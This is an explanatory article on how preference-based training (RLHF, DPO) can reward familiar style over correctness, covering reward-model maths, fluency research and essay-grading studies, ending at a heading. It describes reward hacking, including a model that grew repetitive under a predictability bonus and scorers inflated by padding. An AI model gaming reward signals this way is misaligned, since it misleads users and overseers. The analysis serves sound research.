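# Reward signals that favor conventional style over correctness, and their effects on language models

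## How people's ratings become a training signal

Companies that build chatbots train their language models partly on human opinion. People read two answers to the same question and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their picks, and the chatbot's model then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has done a lot to make models useful, but people respond to how an answer reads as well as to whether it is right, so some of what the model learns is style.

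Conventional style here means the wording, register, layout and idiom that readers are used to in a given kind of text. Correctness means that an answer is true, a proof is valid or a program works, however it is presented. If training rewards conventional style where it was meant to reward correctness, models' answers could become more alike and their errors harder to notice.

Suppose someone asks whether 2100 will be a leap year. One answer reads, "Nope. Century years only count if 400 goes into them, and it doesn't go into 2100." The other opens with "Yes, 2100 is a leap year" in bold, followed by three bullet points: leap years are divisible by 4; 2100 ÷ 4 = 525 with no remainder; so February 2100 will have 29 days. The second answer is wrong, but it looks careful and its arithmetic is correct. An annotator (someone who compares answers for a company) who has forgotten the rule about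 centuries could easily choose it.

### From raw text to a score

Training starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. It might answer a question about leap years, or it might continue with more questions about leap years, since lists of questions are common on the web.

The next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who worked mostly in English, to write good answers to prompts. The SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts. The model therefore picks up the contractors' register before anyone compares its answers.

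The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. Other projects use a sliding scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". But Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that the training step often records only which answer was preferred, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. Lambert also stresses that the winning answer need not be right, because it only had to beat the other answers shown, and all of them may be wrong.

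The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high for such a complex task. That still leaves many close calls, in which a neat layout could tip the choice. Ratings also depend on the instructions. OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when criteria conflicted during training, and asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only for the final evaluation.

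No company can afford to have people rate every answer a model produces in training, so it fits a reward model: a model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The link between the numbers and the annotators' choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

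The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. If the reward model gives the bulleted leap-year answer 2.0 and the plain one 0.9, the difference is 1.1, and the formula gives a probability of 0.75 that an annotator prefers the bulleted answer. Fitting starts from the annotators' choices and finds the scores that make those choices most probable. If three in four annotators choose the bulleted answer, those scores differ by about 1.1. Adding ten points to both scores would not change the probability, because the formula uses only their difference.

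The formula doesn't record why an annotator chose one text over the other. The reward model is trained on the prompt, the two texts and the annotator's choice, so any feature of the texts that helps predict the choice can raise the score. The preferences it learns don't seem peculiar to individual annotators. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on ratings from four-fifths of their contractors and tested them on ratings from the remaining fifth, accuracy fell only from about 72 to about 70 percent. They cautioned that the procedure fits a model to the preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their own contractors and researchers.

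### Training against the score

In the last stage, the SFT model is trained with reinforcement learning, where the model being trained is called the policy. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels for this stage.

Left alone, this process would chase the score anywhere, including into odd text that no annotator ever rated. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), one of the first applications of the method to language models, therefore added a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, and later work kept it. The policy maximizes, on average over its own answers,

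score − β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. β sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety by stopping the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

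The penalty limits the drift but doesn't correct the score. In the exact solution to this optimization problem, the policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to give either of the two leap-year answers, whose scores are 1.1 points apart. With β at 1, the ideal policy gives the wrong answer three times as often as the right one, matching the annotators. With β at 0.5, the ratio is nine to one. With β at 0.1, it is about 59,000 to one, so a preference held by most annotators can become an answer the model gives almost every time.

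The ratings still carry some information about correctness, because annotators notice errors and the reward model learns from those judgments along with their other preferences. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3, its base model.

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, rearranges the exact solution above to give the score. The score equals β times the log ratio of the policy's probability to the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two scores. Developers can therefore train the policy directly on pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer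 and lowering that of the rejected one, with the largest adjustments where the policy has the pair in the wrong order. DPO is simpler and takes less compute, but it doesn't protect against raters' preference for style, because it learns from the same choices through the same formula.

Sometimes the answers are compared by a model judge, a general language model prompted to grade or compare them, instead of a person. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) treats reward models and model judges as two uses of the same kind of tool. A reward model supplies scores for training, while a judge picks winners, which researchers use to compute how often one chatbot beats another. Judges also supply training data. According to Lambert, many teams new to RLHF use AI feedback in place of human comparisons, and the mix of human and AI feedback behind the latest models is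 not public. Some fields, such as mathematics, don't need a judge because a program can check the final answer and label the correct solution as the chosen one, so style has much less influence on the outcome.

### When a preference for style is a mistake

Some stylistic choices make a response better. A recipe in numbered steps is easier to cook from than the same recipe in one long paragraph, so an annotator has good reason to prefer the numbered version.

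Other features only tend to accompany quality. Long answers are more often thorough, and technical vocabulary more often comes from people who know the subject. Length and jargon then serve as proxies, measurable features that stand in for quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues show how easily a model can produce the proxy without the quality. Their plain answer to a question about exercise says that it helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight. The jargon version, in which physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis", adds no information.

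Some styles belong to a social group, such as a dialect, the idiom of people writing in their second language, or the manner of a profession. These styles may have no connection with quality. Newman, Sanson and colleagues (2014), in *People with Easier to Pronounce Names Promote Truthiness of Claims*, found that people judged claims more favorably when the claims were attributed to someone with an easily pronounced name. Which names are easy depends on the languages a reader knows, so a reader who judges by ease is also judging partly by who the writer is.

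It is reasonable to reward clear writing and a useful layout, but a mistake to reward a proxy or a group's style for its own sake. These are hard to separate in practice because the same feature can help or harm. Numbered points help a recipe but can ruin an argument. Proxies can still be useful. An annotator with two minutes and no expertise will probably do better by trusting the more thorough-looking answer than by choosing at random. But the proxy works only while the feature and the quality occur together, and training against a score rewards a model for producing the feature in whatever way is easiest.

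### Why annotators might favor the familiar

Psychologists had reason to expect a preference for the familiar long before chatbots. In the classic demonstration, *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (Zajonc, 1968), 72 people took part in what they thought was a study of pronunciation. The study used twelve seven-letter nonsense words, and each person saw some of them once, others up to 25 times, and two not at all. Zajonc then told them that the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess, on a seven-point scale, whether each meant something good or bad. The more often people had seen a word, the better they thought its meaning was, and this held for all twelve words. Zajonc varied which words appeared often from person to person, so the pleasant sound of a particular word cannot explain the result. The effect was much the same with made-up Chinese-like characters that nobody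 pronounced.

The gains shrink quickly, however. Ratings rose with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from one exposure to two raised them about as much as going from ten to twenty. Zajonc used this to explain why another team had found no effect with ordinary English words. Seeing a word ten more times hardly changes its rating if people have already seen it thousands of times. If mere exposure affects annotators, it probably leads them to prefer a stock phrase to an odd one, but repeating the stock phrase once more probably has almost no effect.

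People can come to like something more without seeing it repeatedly. *Effects of perceptual fluency on affective judgments* (Reber, Winkielman and Schwarz, 1998) showed that people found pictures prettier or liked them more when higher contrast, longer display or a matching image flashed beforehand made them easier to take in. This subjective ease is called processing fluency.

Fluency seems to affect whether people believe a text, as well as whether they like it. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) reviews the experiments. In the first, from 1977, people rated trivia statements in two sessions and thought the ones they had heard before were more likely to be true. Many laboratories have since repeated this result. In another, people found an aphorism truer when it rhymed than when it made the same point without the rhyme.

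The evidence that visual ease affects judged truth is weaker than the evidence for repetition and wording. *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) reported that 229 students more often judged statements of the form "City A is in Country B" true when their color made them easier to read. A later study suggested that the effect is strongest when an easy statement follows several harder ones, which would be a problem for side-by-side comparisons. But *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments*, a replication attempt with two online experiments, found no effect of color contrast on judged truth, whether or not the easy statement followed harder ones, even though people read the high-contrast statements faster.

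The study closest to the case of language models is *Truth from familiar turns of phrase* (Zhang and Schwarz, 2020). Zhang and Schwarz first established from a large body of text that "more than" appears with large numbers more often than "less than" does. They then found that people more readily accept a claim they have never met before when it uses such familiar combinations. A base model learns this sort of regularity and gives common combinations a high probability.

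Reber and Unkelbach argue that it is reasonable to trust fluent text if most of the statements a person meets are true. Familiar statements are then true more often than not, so ease of reading is a fair cue to truth. They also review an experiment showing that people can unlearn this habit. After practicing on statements where the easy-to-read ones were always false, participants took ease as a sign of falsehood. The cue is less reliable for a language model's answers, because a model writes smoothly whether or not what it writes is correct. Annotators bring to those answers a habit formed on text by people, who usually needed to know something about a subject to write smoothly about it.

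These findings are a reason to look for the bias in annotators, but they don't measure its size. The students judging trivia had little to go on except how easy a statement was to process, whereas annotators have instructions and often a search engine, and some are experts. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless draws on this literature to hypothesize a "typicality bias" in preference data, meaning that when correctness is equal, annotators favor text to which a base model assigns higher probability. The paper represents this bias as one extra term in the reward.

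### Where the evidence comes from

Researchers can use a mathematical model to calculate how a given preference for familiar text would affect a trained language model, but they have to measure the preference itself in people. The longest record of such measurements comes from essay grading. For example, researchers give graders the same essay with clean or faulty spelling, so any change in the marks must come from the style. However, a teacher grading essays has a different job from an annotator comparing chatbot answers. Code review adds a check that essays lack, since a program passes or fails its tests regardless of the reviewer's opinion.

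Companies train on records of annotators' choices. In these records, well-presented answers are often better answers too, so statistics can only partly separate the effects of presentation and quality. With reward models and model judges, researchers can write two versions of an answer that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature, and compare the scores. The exercise answers above are such a pair. A difference in scores shows that the feature affects the scoring model, but doesn't yet show that it affects the chatbot.

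Testing claims about the chatbot itself requires studies that compare a model's answers before and after preference training, and experiments that count how many wrong answers people accept as right. Attempted fixes also provide evidence. If developers stop rewarding a feature and it becomes less common in the model's answers while correctness holds steady, the reward probably caused it.

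## Theory: how a small preference for familiar text changes a trained model

The exact solution to training with a KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β). Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the typicality bias, change only the score in this solution to show how annotators' slight preference for familiar text can become a strong one in the trained model.

### Familiarity as part of the score

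Zhang and colleagues write the score of an answer as

score = u + α × log p

p is the probability of the base model giving this answer to the prompt. Its logarithm is 0 if the base model is certain to give the answer, and becomes more negative as the answer becomes less likely. The true utility, u, is the score the answer would get if annotators judged only how well it does the task. The weight α sets how much familiarity affects the score. When α is 1, an answer twice as probable as another with the same utility scores 0.69 points more (the natural logarithm of 2). The paper also includes a noise term, but it depends only on the prompt and does not affect the result.

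Putting this score into the exact solution gives

new probability ∝ p × e^((u + α log p)/β) = p^(1 + α/β) × e^(u/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; the results still need rescaling to add up to one. The second step works because e^(k log p) equals p^k. Zhang and colleagues call the exponent γ, so γ = 1 + α/β. If annotators have no bias, α is zero, γ is 1, and training changes the base probabilities only through u. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which raises the probability of already common answers relative to rare ones.

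A base model might give three equally funny jokes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Because u is the same for all three, it cancels out. At γ = 2, the trained model's probabilities are the squares of these, rescaled to sum to 1.

| | Base model | γ = 2 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke A | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Joke B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Joke C | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |

The bias behind the last column can be very small, because γ depends on the ratio of α to β. With α at 0.1, joke A scores only 0.18 points more than joke C, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that annotators will prefer A to C about 54 percent of the time. Few people would notice a bias that small in the ratings. But if β is 0.025, γ is 5, and the trained model tells joke C about once in 8,000 attempts. A penalty that weak is not unusual. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a model with β at 0.02 in *Reward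 Bias Substitution*, although the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the scores.

### How the right answer can lose

A preference for familiar text makes jokes less varied, and it can also make answers less accurate when one answer is right and another is wrong. In a new version of the leap-year example, the starting model gives the conventional, bulleted, wrong answer with probability 0.9 and the plain, right one with probability 0.1, and the right answer's true utility is higher by 3β.

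Without bias, that advantage multiplies the right answer's weight by e³, or about 20. Its weight becomes 0.1 × 20 = 2.0, against 0.9 for the wrong answer, so the trained model is right about 69 percent of the time. When α equals β, γ is 2, so both base probabilities are squared. The weights are then 0.01 × 20 = 0.20 for the right answer and 0.81 for the wrong one, and the model is right about 20 percent of the time.

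The reward still ranks the right answer higher in this case. The wrong answer is nine times as probable, so it gains a familiarity bonus of α × ln 9, or about 2.2β, but it loses 3β on utility. A developer who checked the reward model by comparing its scores for the two answers would count this pair as a success.

For the right answer to become the likelier output, its true advantage must exceed

(α + β) × ln 9

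The α term comes from annotators' preference for familiar text, and the β term comes from the penalty that holds the policy near a starting model that prefers the wrong answer. When α equals β, the right answer needs an advantage of about 4.4β. For other pairs of answers, the ratio of their base probabilities replaces the 9.

Weakening the penalty β can raise or lower the share of right answers. With α at 1 and a true advantage of 3 points, which exceeds the familiarity bonus of 2.2, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises the share from 20 percent to over 99. With an advantage of only 2 points, the same change lowers it from 8 percent to under 2, whereas an unbiased reward would have brought it close to 100. A weaker penalty amplifies whatever the total score favors, so a modest bias does the most damage where annotators can barely tell the right answer from the wrong one.

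### Why more ratings need not help

Collecting more ratings reduces random error in the reward model, but it may not show whether annotators were responding to quality or to a style that came with it. Suppose that in every pair of answers in a dataset, the better-reasoned one has headings and the other has none, and that annotators' choices imply a reward gap of two points. A reward model could fit these choices by giving two points for better reasoning, two points for headings, or one point for each. All three versions predict the same choice probabilities, so a million more pairs of this kind would not distinguish them. But a policy trained on the headings-only version can get two points by adding headings to a badly reasoned answer.

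This is a simple case of a general problem that Lamparth and colleagues review: many reward functions explain the same preference data, however large the sample, and a feature that merely accompanies quality can be impossible to tell from one that matters. Unlike the imagined dataset, real ones contain some well-reasoned answers without headings, and pairs that include them help the reward model separate reasoning from formatting. If those pairs are rare, the reward model has little evidence to separate the two, and it may be wrong about exactly the kind of answers the policy produces after training.

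Even a dataset with many such pairs measures only what annotators prefer. If annotators like headings for their own sake, more data makes the estimate of that preference more precise but doesn't remove it from the reward model.

Lamparth and colleagues add that correct rankings alone do not determine how the policy will behave. Multiplying all scores by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. In the leap-year example, doubling every score raises the chance of a right answer from 20 to 36 percent without changing the order of any pair.

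### When familiar style is good evidence

It may be unfair to call this preference a bias. Suppose an annotator who has two minutes to check two answers can pick the right one 60 percent of the time, and knows from experience that the more conventional answer is right 70 percent of the time. If the two methods make independent errors and lead to different answers, the conventional answer has about a 61 percent chance of being right, so the annotator should choose it.

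There is also good evidence that text a model finds probable is more often correct. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) sampled answers from base models using a method designed to approximate the base probability raised to a power, which is what the formula of Zhang and colleagues gives when utilities are equal. The method used no training or external reward, yet it nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science questions, and did better on some tasks.

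In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) showed that Karan and Du's method doesn't really reach the power distribution with a realistic amount of computing, and mostly picks out high-probability text. They then trained models toward the distribution directly. Their reward was only the log-probability term, weighted to give γ = 4, so the experiment tests Zhang and colleagues' formula without the true utility. A 7-billion-parameter chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, improved from 73.1 to 78.4 percent on competition mathematics and from 35.9 to 41.0 percent on graduate-level science questions. A weaker model, Phi-3.5-mini, gained about five points in mathematics and almost nothing in science. Some of the mathematics gain could be had without this training, by making both models choose likelier words as they wrote.

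A reward for familiarity can improve accuracy because sharpening makes a model give its most common answer almost every time. Suppose a question has three possible answers, exactly one of which is right, and the base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are also the true chances of each being right. A model that answers in those proportions will be right 46 percent of the time. At γ = 5, it nearly always gives the first answer and is right 59 percent of the time. The gain comes from questions whose usual answer is right. On questions whose usual answer is wrong, the model makes the same mistake almost every time, so asking it again doesn't help. Talwar and colleagues found something like this when they counted the problems a model solved at least once in many attempts. Mild sharpening, at γ = 1.5, raised that number, but stronger sharpening lowered it.

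So it is reasonable for an annotator to trust familiar style, at least for answers like the ones people have already seen. But the 70 percent in the example applies to answers that nobody had optimized to look conventional, and a policy trained to produce that style can use it in wrong answers too. An annotator might notice this and adjust, but a reward model fitted to the earlier ratings keeps rewarding the style until someone refits it.

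When a model is trained to produce familiar text, its familiarity score can stop tracking the quality of its answers. When Talwar and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen, which had not learned from chat examples how long an answer should be, its answers became very short. Every extra word lowers the probability of the whole text, so the reward favored shorter answers.

The other experiment rewarded the average probability per token (a token is a word or part of one), and the answers went wrong in the opposite direction. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes a model trained on the verdicts of an automatic check, with a bonus for predictable wording whenever the check gave an answer a positive reward. Surprise, the average negative log-probability per token, fell from 1.50 to 0.68, which means the typical token's probability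 under the original model rose from about 0.22 to 0.51. The answers became very repetitive, since repeated text is easy to predict. Their average length grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and their quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

Both experiments are more extreme than ordinary RLHF. Annotators don't reward log-probability itself, and few would choose a page of repetition. A real reward model also scores content, which limits the damage. But the experiments counter the argument that annotators are sensible to favor familiar text because it tends to be better. In each experiment, a cue that correlates with quality in ordinary text stopped correlating with it after a model was trained on that cue.

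### What the formula assumes

The formula adds familiarity to the score as α × log p, but it isn't obvious that annotators' preferences have this form. The psychological experiments on repetition and fluency didn't measure how people respond to the probability of a whole answer. Log-probability also depends on content as well as style. Common misconceptions are probable text, so the term rewards conventional claims along with conventional wording.

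The derivation uses the log-probability of the entire answer, but Zhang and colleagues used the average per token when they estimated α from people's ratings, and the choice matters more for longer answers. Suppose two 200-token answers have averages that differ by 0.1, so their totals differ by 20. With α equal to β, the whole-answer version of the bias multiplies the odds in favor of the more familiar answer by about 485 million, while the per-token version multiplies them by 1.1. An estimate of α made on one scale therefore can't be used directly to calculate γ on the other. The per-token version seems closer to how people read, because someone who cared about the probability of the whole text would nearly always prefer the shorter answer. If so, the bias still favors familiar text, but much less strongly than the simple formula suggests.

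The formula also uses the same model, p, both to measure how familiar a text is to annotators and as the starting point from which the KL penalty measures drift. In the usual procedure, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, that starting point is the SFT model, not the base model. If familiarity follows some other distribution q, the result is p × q^(α/β) × e^(u/β). Training still favors familiar text, but the effect is no longer a single exponent on p, and an answer that the SFT model rarely gives could become more likely if annotators know it from elsewhere.

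*One Bias After Another* (2026) compares reward scores with how probable a text is under one language model relative to a panel of ten, which gives some evidence of how closely reward models track particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, although every reward model tested had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some individual language models. Reward models may still favor familiar text in general, because the comparison removes whatever is probable under all ten models. But the results count against assuming that a developer's base model is a good stand-in for annotators' taste.

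Real training doesn't reach the exact solution either. Stopping early leaves the policy between the starting model and the solution, so it drifts less toward familiar text than the formula predicts. But *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training can also overshoot. It considers a reward that only separates valid outputs from invalid ones. The ideal policy would drop the invalid outputs and keep the valid ones in their original proportions. If the network cannot represent that policy, then when β is small, training favors any policy that produces valid outputs more often, even one that has memorized a handful of them. The paper demonstrates this on a toy model and presents it as a qualitative prediction, so it doesn't estimate the size of the overshoot in larger models.

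The assumption of equal utilities matters less. Zhang and colleagues need it for the simplest form of their result, in which only γ shapes the outcome, but they note that nearly equal utilities are enough. The full formula handles unequal utilities, as in the leap-year example. How close the utilities must be for the simpler result depends on β. If the penalty is weak, a difference in quality too small for any annotator to care about can outweigh familiarity.

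### Other explanations of narrowing

Small differences like that could make a model's answers more alike even if the reward had no preference for familiar text. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the objective itself produces narrow models under common settings, because probabilities depend exponentially on scores. With β at 0.001, which the paper uses as an example of a weak penalty, a 0.01-point gap between two answers' scores multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by about 22,000. The effect is the same whether the gap comes from style, quality or error in the reward model.

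GX-Chen and colleagues also point out that when two answers have exactly equal scores, training doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities, whatever the value of β. With equal scores, the three jokes would stay at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Typicality bias adds to their account by explaining why equally good answers would have unequal scores, always in favor of the one that was already common. A weak penalty then magnifies the difference. Zhang and colleagues say the bias makes the algorithmic causes worse.

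The penalty preserves the starting model's biases along with its variety, so it can also favor conventional answers by itself. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that this happens even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. When β is 1, the trained model's odds between two answers are the starting model's odds times the odds implied by people's preferences. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer an unusual answer, but the starting model favors the usual one by nine to one. The trained model will still give the usual answer 79 percent of the time.

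Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two small models and found that the starting model usually put nearly all the probability on one answer in each pair, whereas the reward model's preferences were more moderate. They suspect this happens because the answers differ in length, since a text's probability shrinks roughly exponentially as it gets longer.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to an even more basic part of the method, the goal of maximizing average reward. If several answers earn the same reward, the average is the same whether a policy spreads its probability over all of them or puts it all on one. The reward alone therefore does nothing to keep the policy producing all of them.

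Some narrowing happens without annotators. Karan and Du describe a loss of variety across repeated answers as characteristic of reinforcement learning. The trained models in their comparison learned from automatic checks of mathematical answers, so no one's taste in prose affected the reward. Typicality bias therefore can't be the whole cause. To measure how much it contributes, researchers would have to train two models with the same algorithm and β, one on ordinary preference data and one on the same data with the preference for familiar text removed.

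## Grading experiments: how style changes the marks of human and automated essay graders

Experiments on style and essay marks go back at least to 1927, when a researcher named James had teachers mark four average compositions by high-school seniors, two in good handwriting and two in poor. Two months later the teachers marked them again, after James had switched one from good handwriting to poor and another from poor to good. Compositions of similar quality scored nine points higher when they were neat.

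*It Is More Than Just the Message* (Graham, Harris and Hebert, 2011) describes James's experiment and pools the results of 17 later papers. In nearly all of these, researchers prepared versions of a student's text that had the same content but differed in handwriting, spelling, grammar or print. Teachers, trainee teachers or college instructors then marked them.

| Change to the text | Comparisons | Average change in mark, in standard deviations |
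|---|---|---|
| Poor handwriting | 9 | −0.76 |
| Grammar errors | 5 | −0.56 |
| Typed instead of handwritten | 7 | −0.48 |
| Spelling errors | 5 | −0.38 |

Even the smallest of these effects, for spelling, would move an average paper down to about the 35th percentile. In 12 of the 19 comparisons on handwriting, spelling and grammar, the graders were supposed to score only content.

Typing lowered the marks even though print is easier to read than handwriting. Graders in one study said they preferred handwritten essays, gave their writers the benefit of the doubt, and expected typed work to be polished. The typed copies in these experiments kept all the students' errors. Ease of reading therefore can't fully explain the effects of presentation. Graders also seem to compare a text with what they expect of its kind.

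The effects vary widely around the averages. Poor handwriting lowered school pupils' marks by about one standard deviation but college students' marks by only 0.39. One experiment found a loss of 0.59 when 3 percent of the words were misspelled, while another found no loss at 13 percent. These results are too inconsistent to show how much a single error lowers a mark.

### The halo effect, trait by trait

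Psychologists call it a halo effect when a judgment of one quality shifts because of another, such as when bad spelling lowers an essay's mark for content. *Pursuing fair writing assessment*, by Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues, reviews several experiments on this effect. One of these, by a team in Kiel and Basel, shows that spelling can affect the marks for other qualities of an essay.

The team took four argumentative essays by upper-secondary learners of English, two strong and two weak, on whether people lose their independence as they rely more on technology. It made two versions of each essay, one with few spelling or punctuation errors (about one per 100 words) and one with many (seven per 100 words). Then 51 trainee English teachers each marked all four essays, two with few errors and two with many. They gave each essay an overall mark and separate marks for seven traits.

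The trainees correctly marked the error-filled versions lower for spelling. But they also marked them lower for paragraph organization, support for arguments, grammar, vocabulary and task completion, none of which the researchers had changed. Only the marks for the quality of the introduction and conclusion were unaffected, perhaps because a grader can check it by looking at two places in the text. This halo effect averaged 0.63 standard deviations, and there was no evidence that it was smaller for strong essays than for weak ones.

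The team then tested a warning on 66 other trainees. Before marking, 30 of them read a sentence saying that, according to research, spelling errors strongly influence teachers' judgments of text quality. The other 36 read a general request to be balanced and fair. This time, spelling affected the marks for all six other traits. The warning reduced its effect on the marks for support for arguments, vocabulary and task completion, but made no significant difference to the other three. Adding one sentence takes very little effort, so even a partial improvement is worthwhile. However, the experiment used only four essays, and the trainees always gave the overall mark first, which may have made the separate marks reflect a general impression.

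In these experiments, good content lost marks because of bad style. Training a chatbot carries the opposite risk of rewarding bad content for its style. Trüb and colleagues describe a test of this by Rezaei and Lovorn, whose graders used a rubric, a written list of criteria. The graders rated the content of one text favorably when it had good grammar and spelling but didn't address the required subject. They gave low content ratings to a text that addressed the subject but was full of mechanical errors. The test used only two texts, but it comes closest of the human grading experiments here to an annotator choosing a polished wrong answer.

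In their own study, Trüb and colleagues had 200 trainee teachers mark unaltered stories by sixth-graders in their fourth year of English. Each trainee marked four stories from a pool of 34 on nine traits. Two experts had already rated every story on the same traits. For each trait, a regression estimated how well each of the nine expert ratings predicted the trainees' marks with the other eight held constant. If trainees marked grammar on grammar alone, only the experts' grammar rating would predict their grammar marks.

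Vocabulary and spelling each affected the trainees' marks for seven of the other eight traits. The experts' ratings of spelling (a coefficient of 0.27) and vocabulary (0.24) significantly predicted the trainees' marks for grammatical correctness, but the experts' ratings of grammatical correctness itself did not (0.10). The trainees' and experts' marks for that trait still correlated at 0.50. Someone who checked only this agreement would have concluded that the trainees could judge grammar reasonably well, when most of the agreement came from other features of the stories.

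This result depends on the experts having judged each trait separately. The researchers checked the expert ratings for signs of a halo effect and found none. Still, grammar and vocabulary are hard to separate in a beginner's story, and 77 percent of the trainees had never assessed an English text.

### Essay length

Length is harder to classify than spelling, because developing an argument takes some space. In *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020) examined whether graders use length as a reasonable sign of quality or give it too much credit.

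The first analysis covered about 2,400 essays that German and Swiss students had written in 30 minutes for a standard test of English. Trained professionals had graded them. The researchers estimated the students' proficiency in English from school grades, reading and listening tests, and the students' opinions of their own writing. These estimates, together with background variables such as gender and country, explained 38 percent of the variance in the marks. Adding word count raised this to 62 percent. The increase may reflect a bias toward length, but longer essays may also show writing skill that the proficiency estimates missed.

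In an experiment, the same team chose 45 essays so that short, medium and long ones had equal marks from the professionals, then asked 84 trainee teachers to grade nine each. The trainees gave the short essays 3.11 points on average and the long ones 2.70. The gap was wider among the weakest essays, where short ones averaged 2.33 and long ones 1.49.

The trainees may have undervalued length, or the professionals may have overvalued it. In the second case, a long essay that the professionals marked 2 is worse than a short one they marked 2, and the trainees were right to mark it lower. Fleckenstein and colleagues favor the first explanation because they find it implausible that beginners would be less biased than trained professionals, but the data fit both. Essays have no answer key, so researchers have to measure one group's bias against another group's marks, which may also be biased.

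Experience does not clearly reduce graders' reliance on length. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite two studies in which researchers expected length to influence experienced graders less than novices. In both, the correlation between length and marks was slightly stronger among the experienced graders. This may be because they were better at recognizing well-developed essays, which tend to be long.

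### How scoring engines took over graders' cues

Older essay-scoring engines worked much like a simple reward model. Developers measured features of each essay, such as its length and vocabulary, and fitted weights so that the weighted sum predicted human marks, regardless of why graders gave those marks.

Word count strongly predicts essay scores. Research that Fleckenstein and colleagues review found that word count alone explained 39 percent of the variance in scores on the essay section of the SAT, the American college admissions test. In another analysis, word count and its square, which lets the benefit of extra words taper off, explained 53 percent of the variance in human ratings.

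Word count can predict marks well even when graders give quality much more weight than length. Suppose each grader's mark equals the essay's quality plus 0.3 times its length, with both measured in standard deviations, and that quality and length correlate at 0.5. Word count alone would then explain 46 percent of the variance in marks. An engine that can count words but can't measure quality would give length a weight of 0.8, because longer essays also tend to be better. If a student padded an essay with empty sentences until it was one standard deviation longer, the human mark would rise by 0.3 points and the engine's by 0.8.

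An automated grading engine can give more weight to a cue that human graders used only a little, and there is some evidence that this has happened. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite a study of a national writing test in which e-rater, a widely used engine, gave essay length more weight than human graders did.

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, describe how easily people could exploit automated essay-scoring engines. Early engines gave higher scores to essays with repeated sentences or paragraphs, and stock phrases such as "in the final analysis" had outsized effects. The problem persisted in more complex designs. Appending a second copy of the response raised the score from one neural-network engine by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale.

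That history doesn't transfer directly to general language models, which can grade an essay without being fitted to human marks. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, compared human and model marks on some 25,000 essays by American pupils. Word count had a correlation of 0.71 with the human marks and 0.47 with those of the open model Llama-3.1-70B. For essays by learners of English, the correlation was lower for the human marks (0.18) than for the model's (0.33). These correlations can't separate padding from well-developed argument, but they suggest that the link between length and a model's marks depends on the essays and the criteria.

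The model graded surface correctness much more harshly than people did. When the prompt only named the traits, it marked the learners' essays about one point lower than human graders did on a five-point scale for grammar and conventions, but only 0.12 points lower for cohesion. Kucia and colleagues suggest that human graders are more lenient when the message is clear. Grammar is supposed to count toward a grammar mark, so the lower marks reflect strictness rather than a halo effect.

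### Telling a model to ignore style

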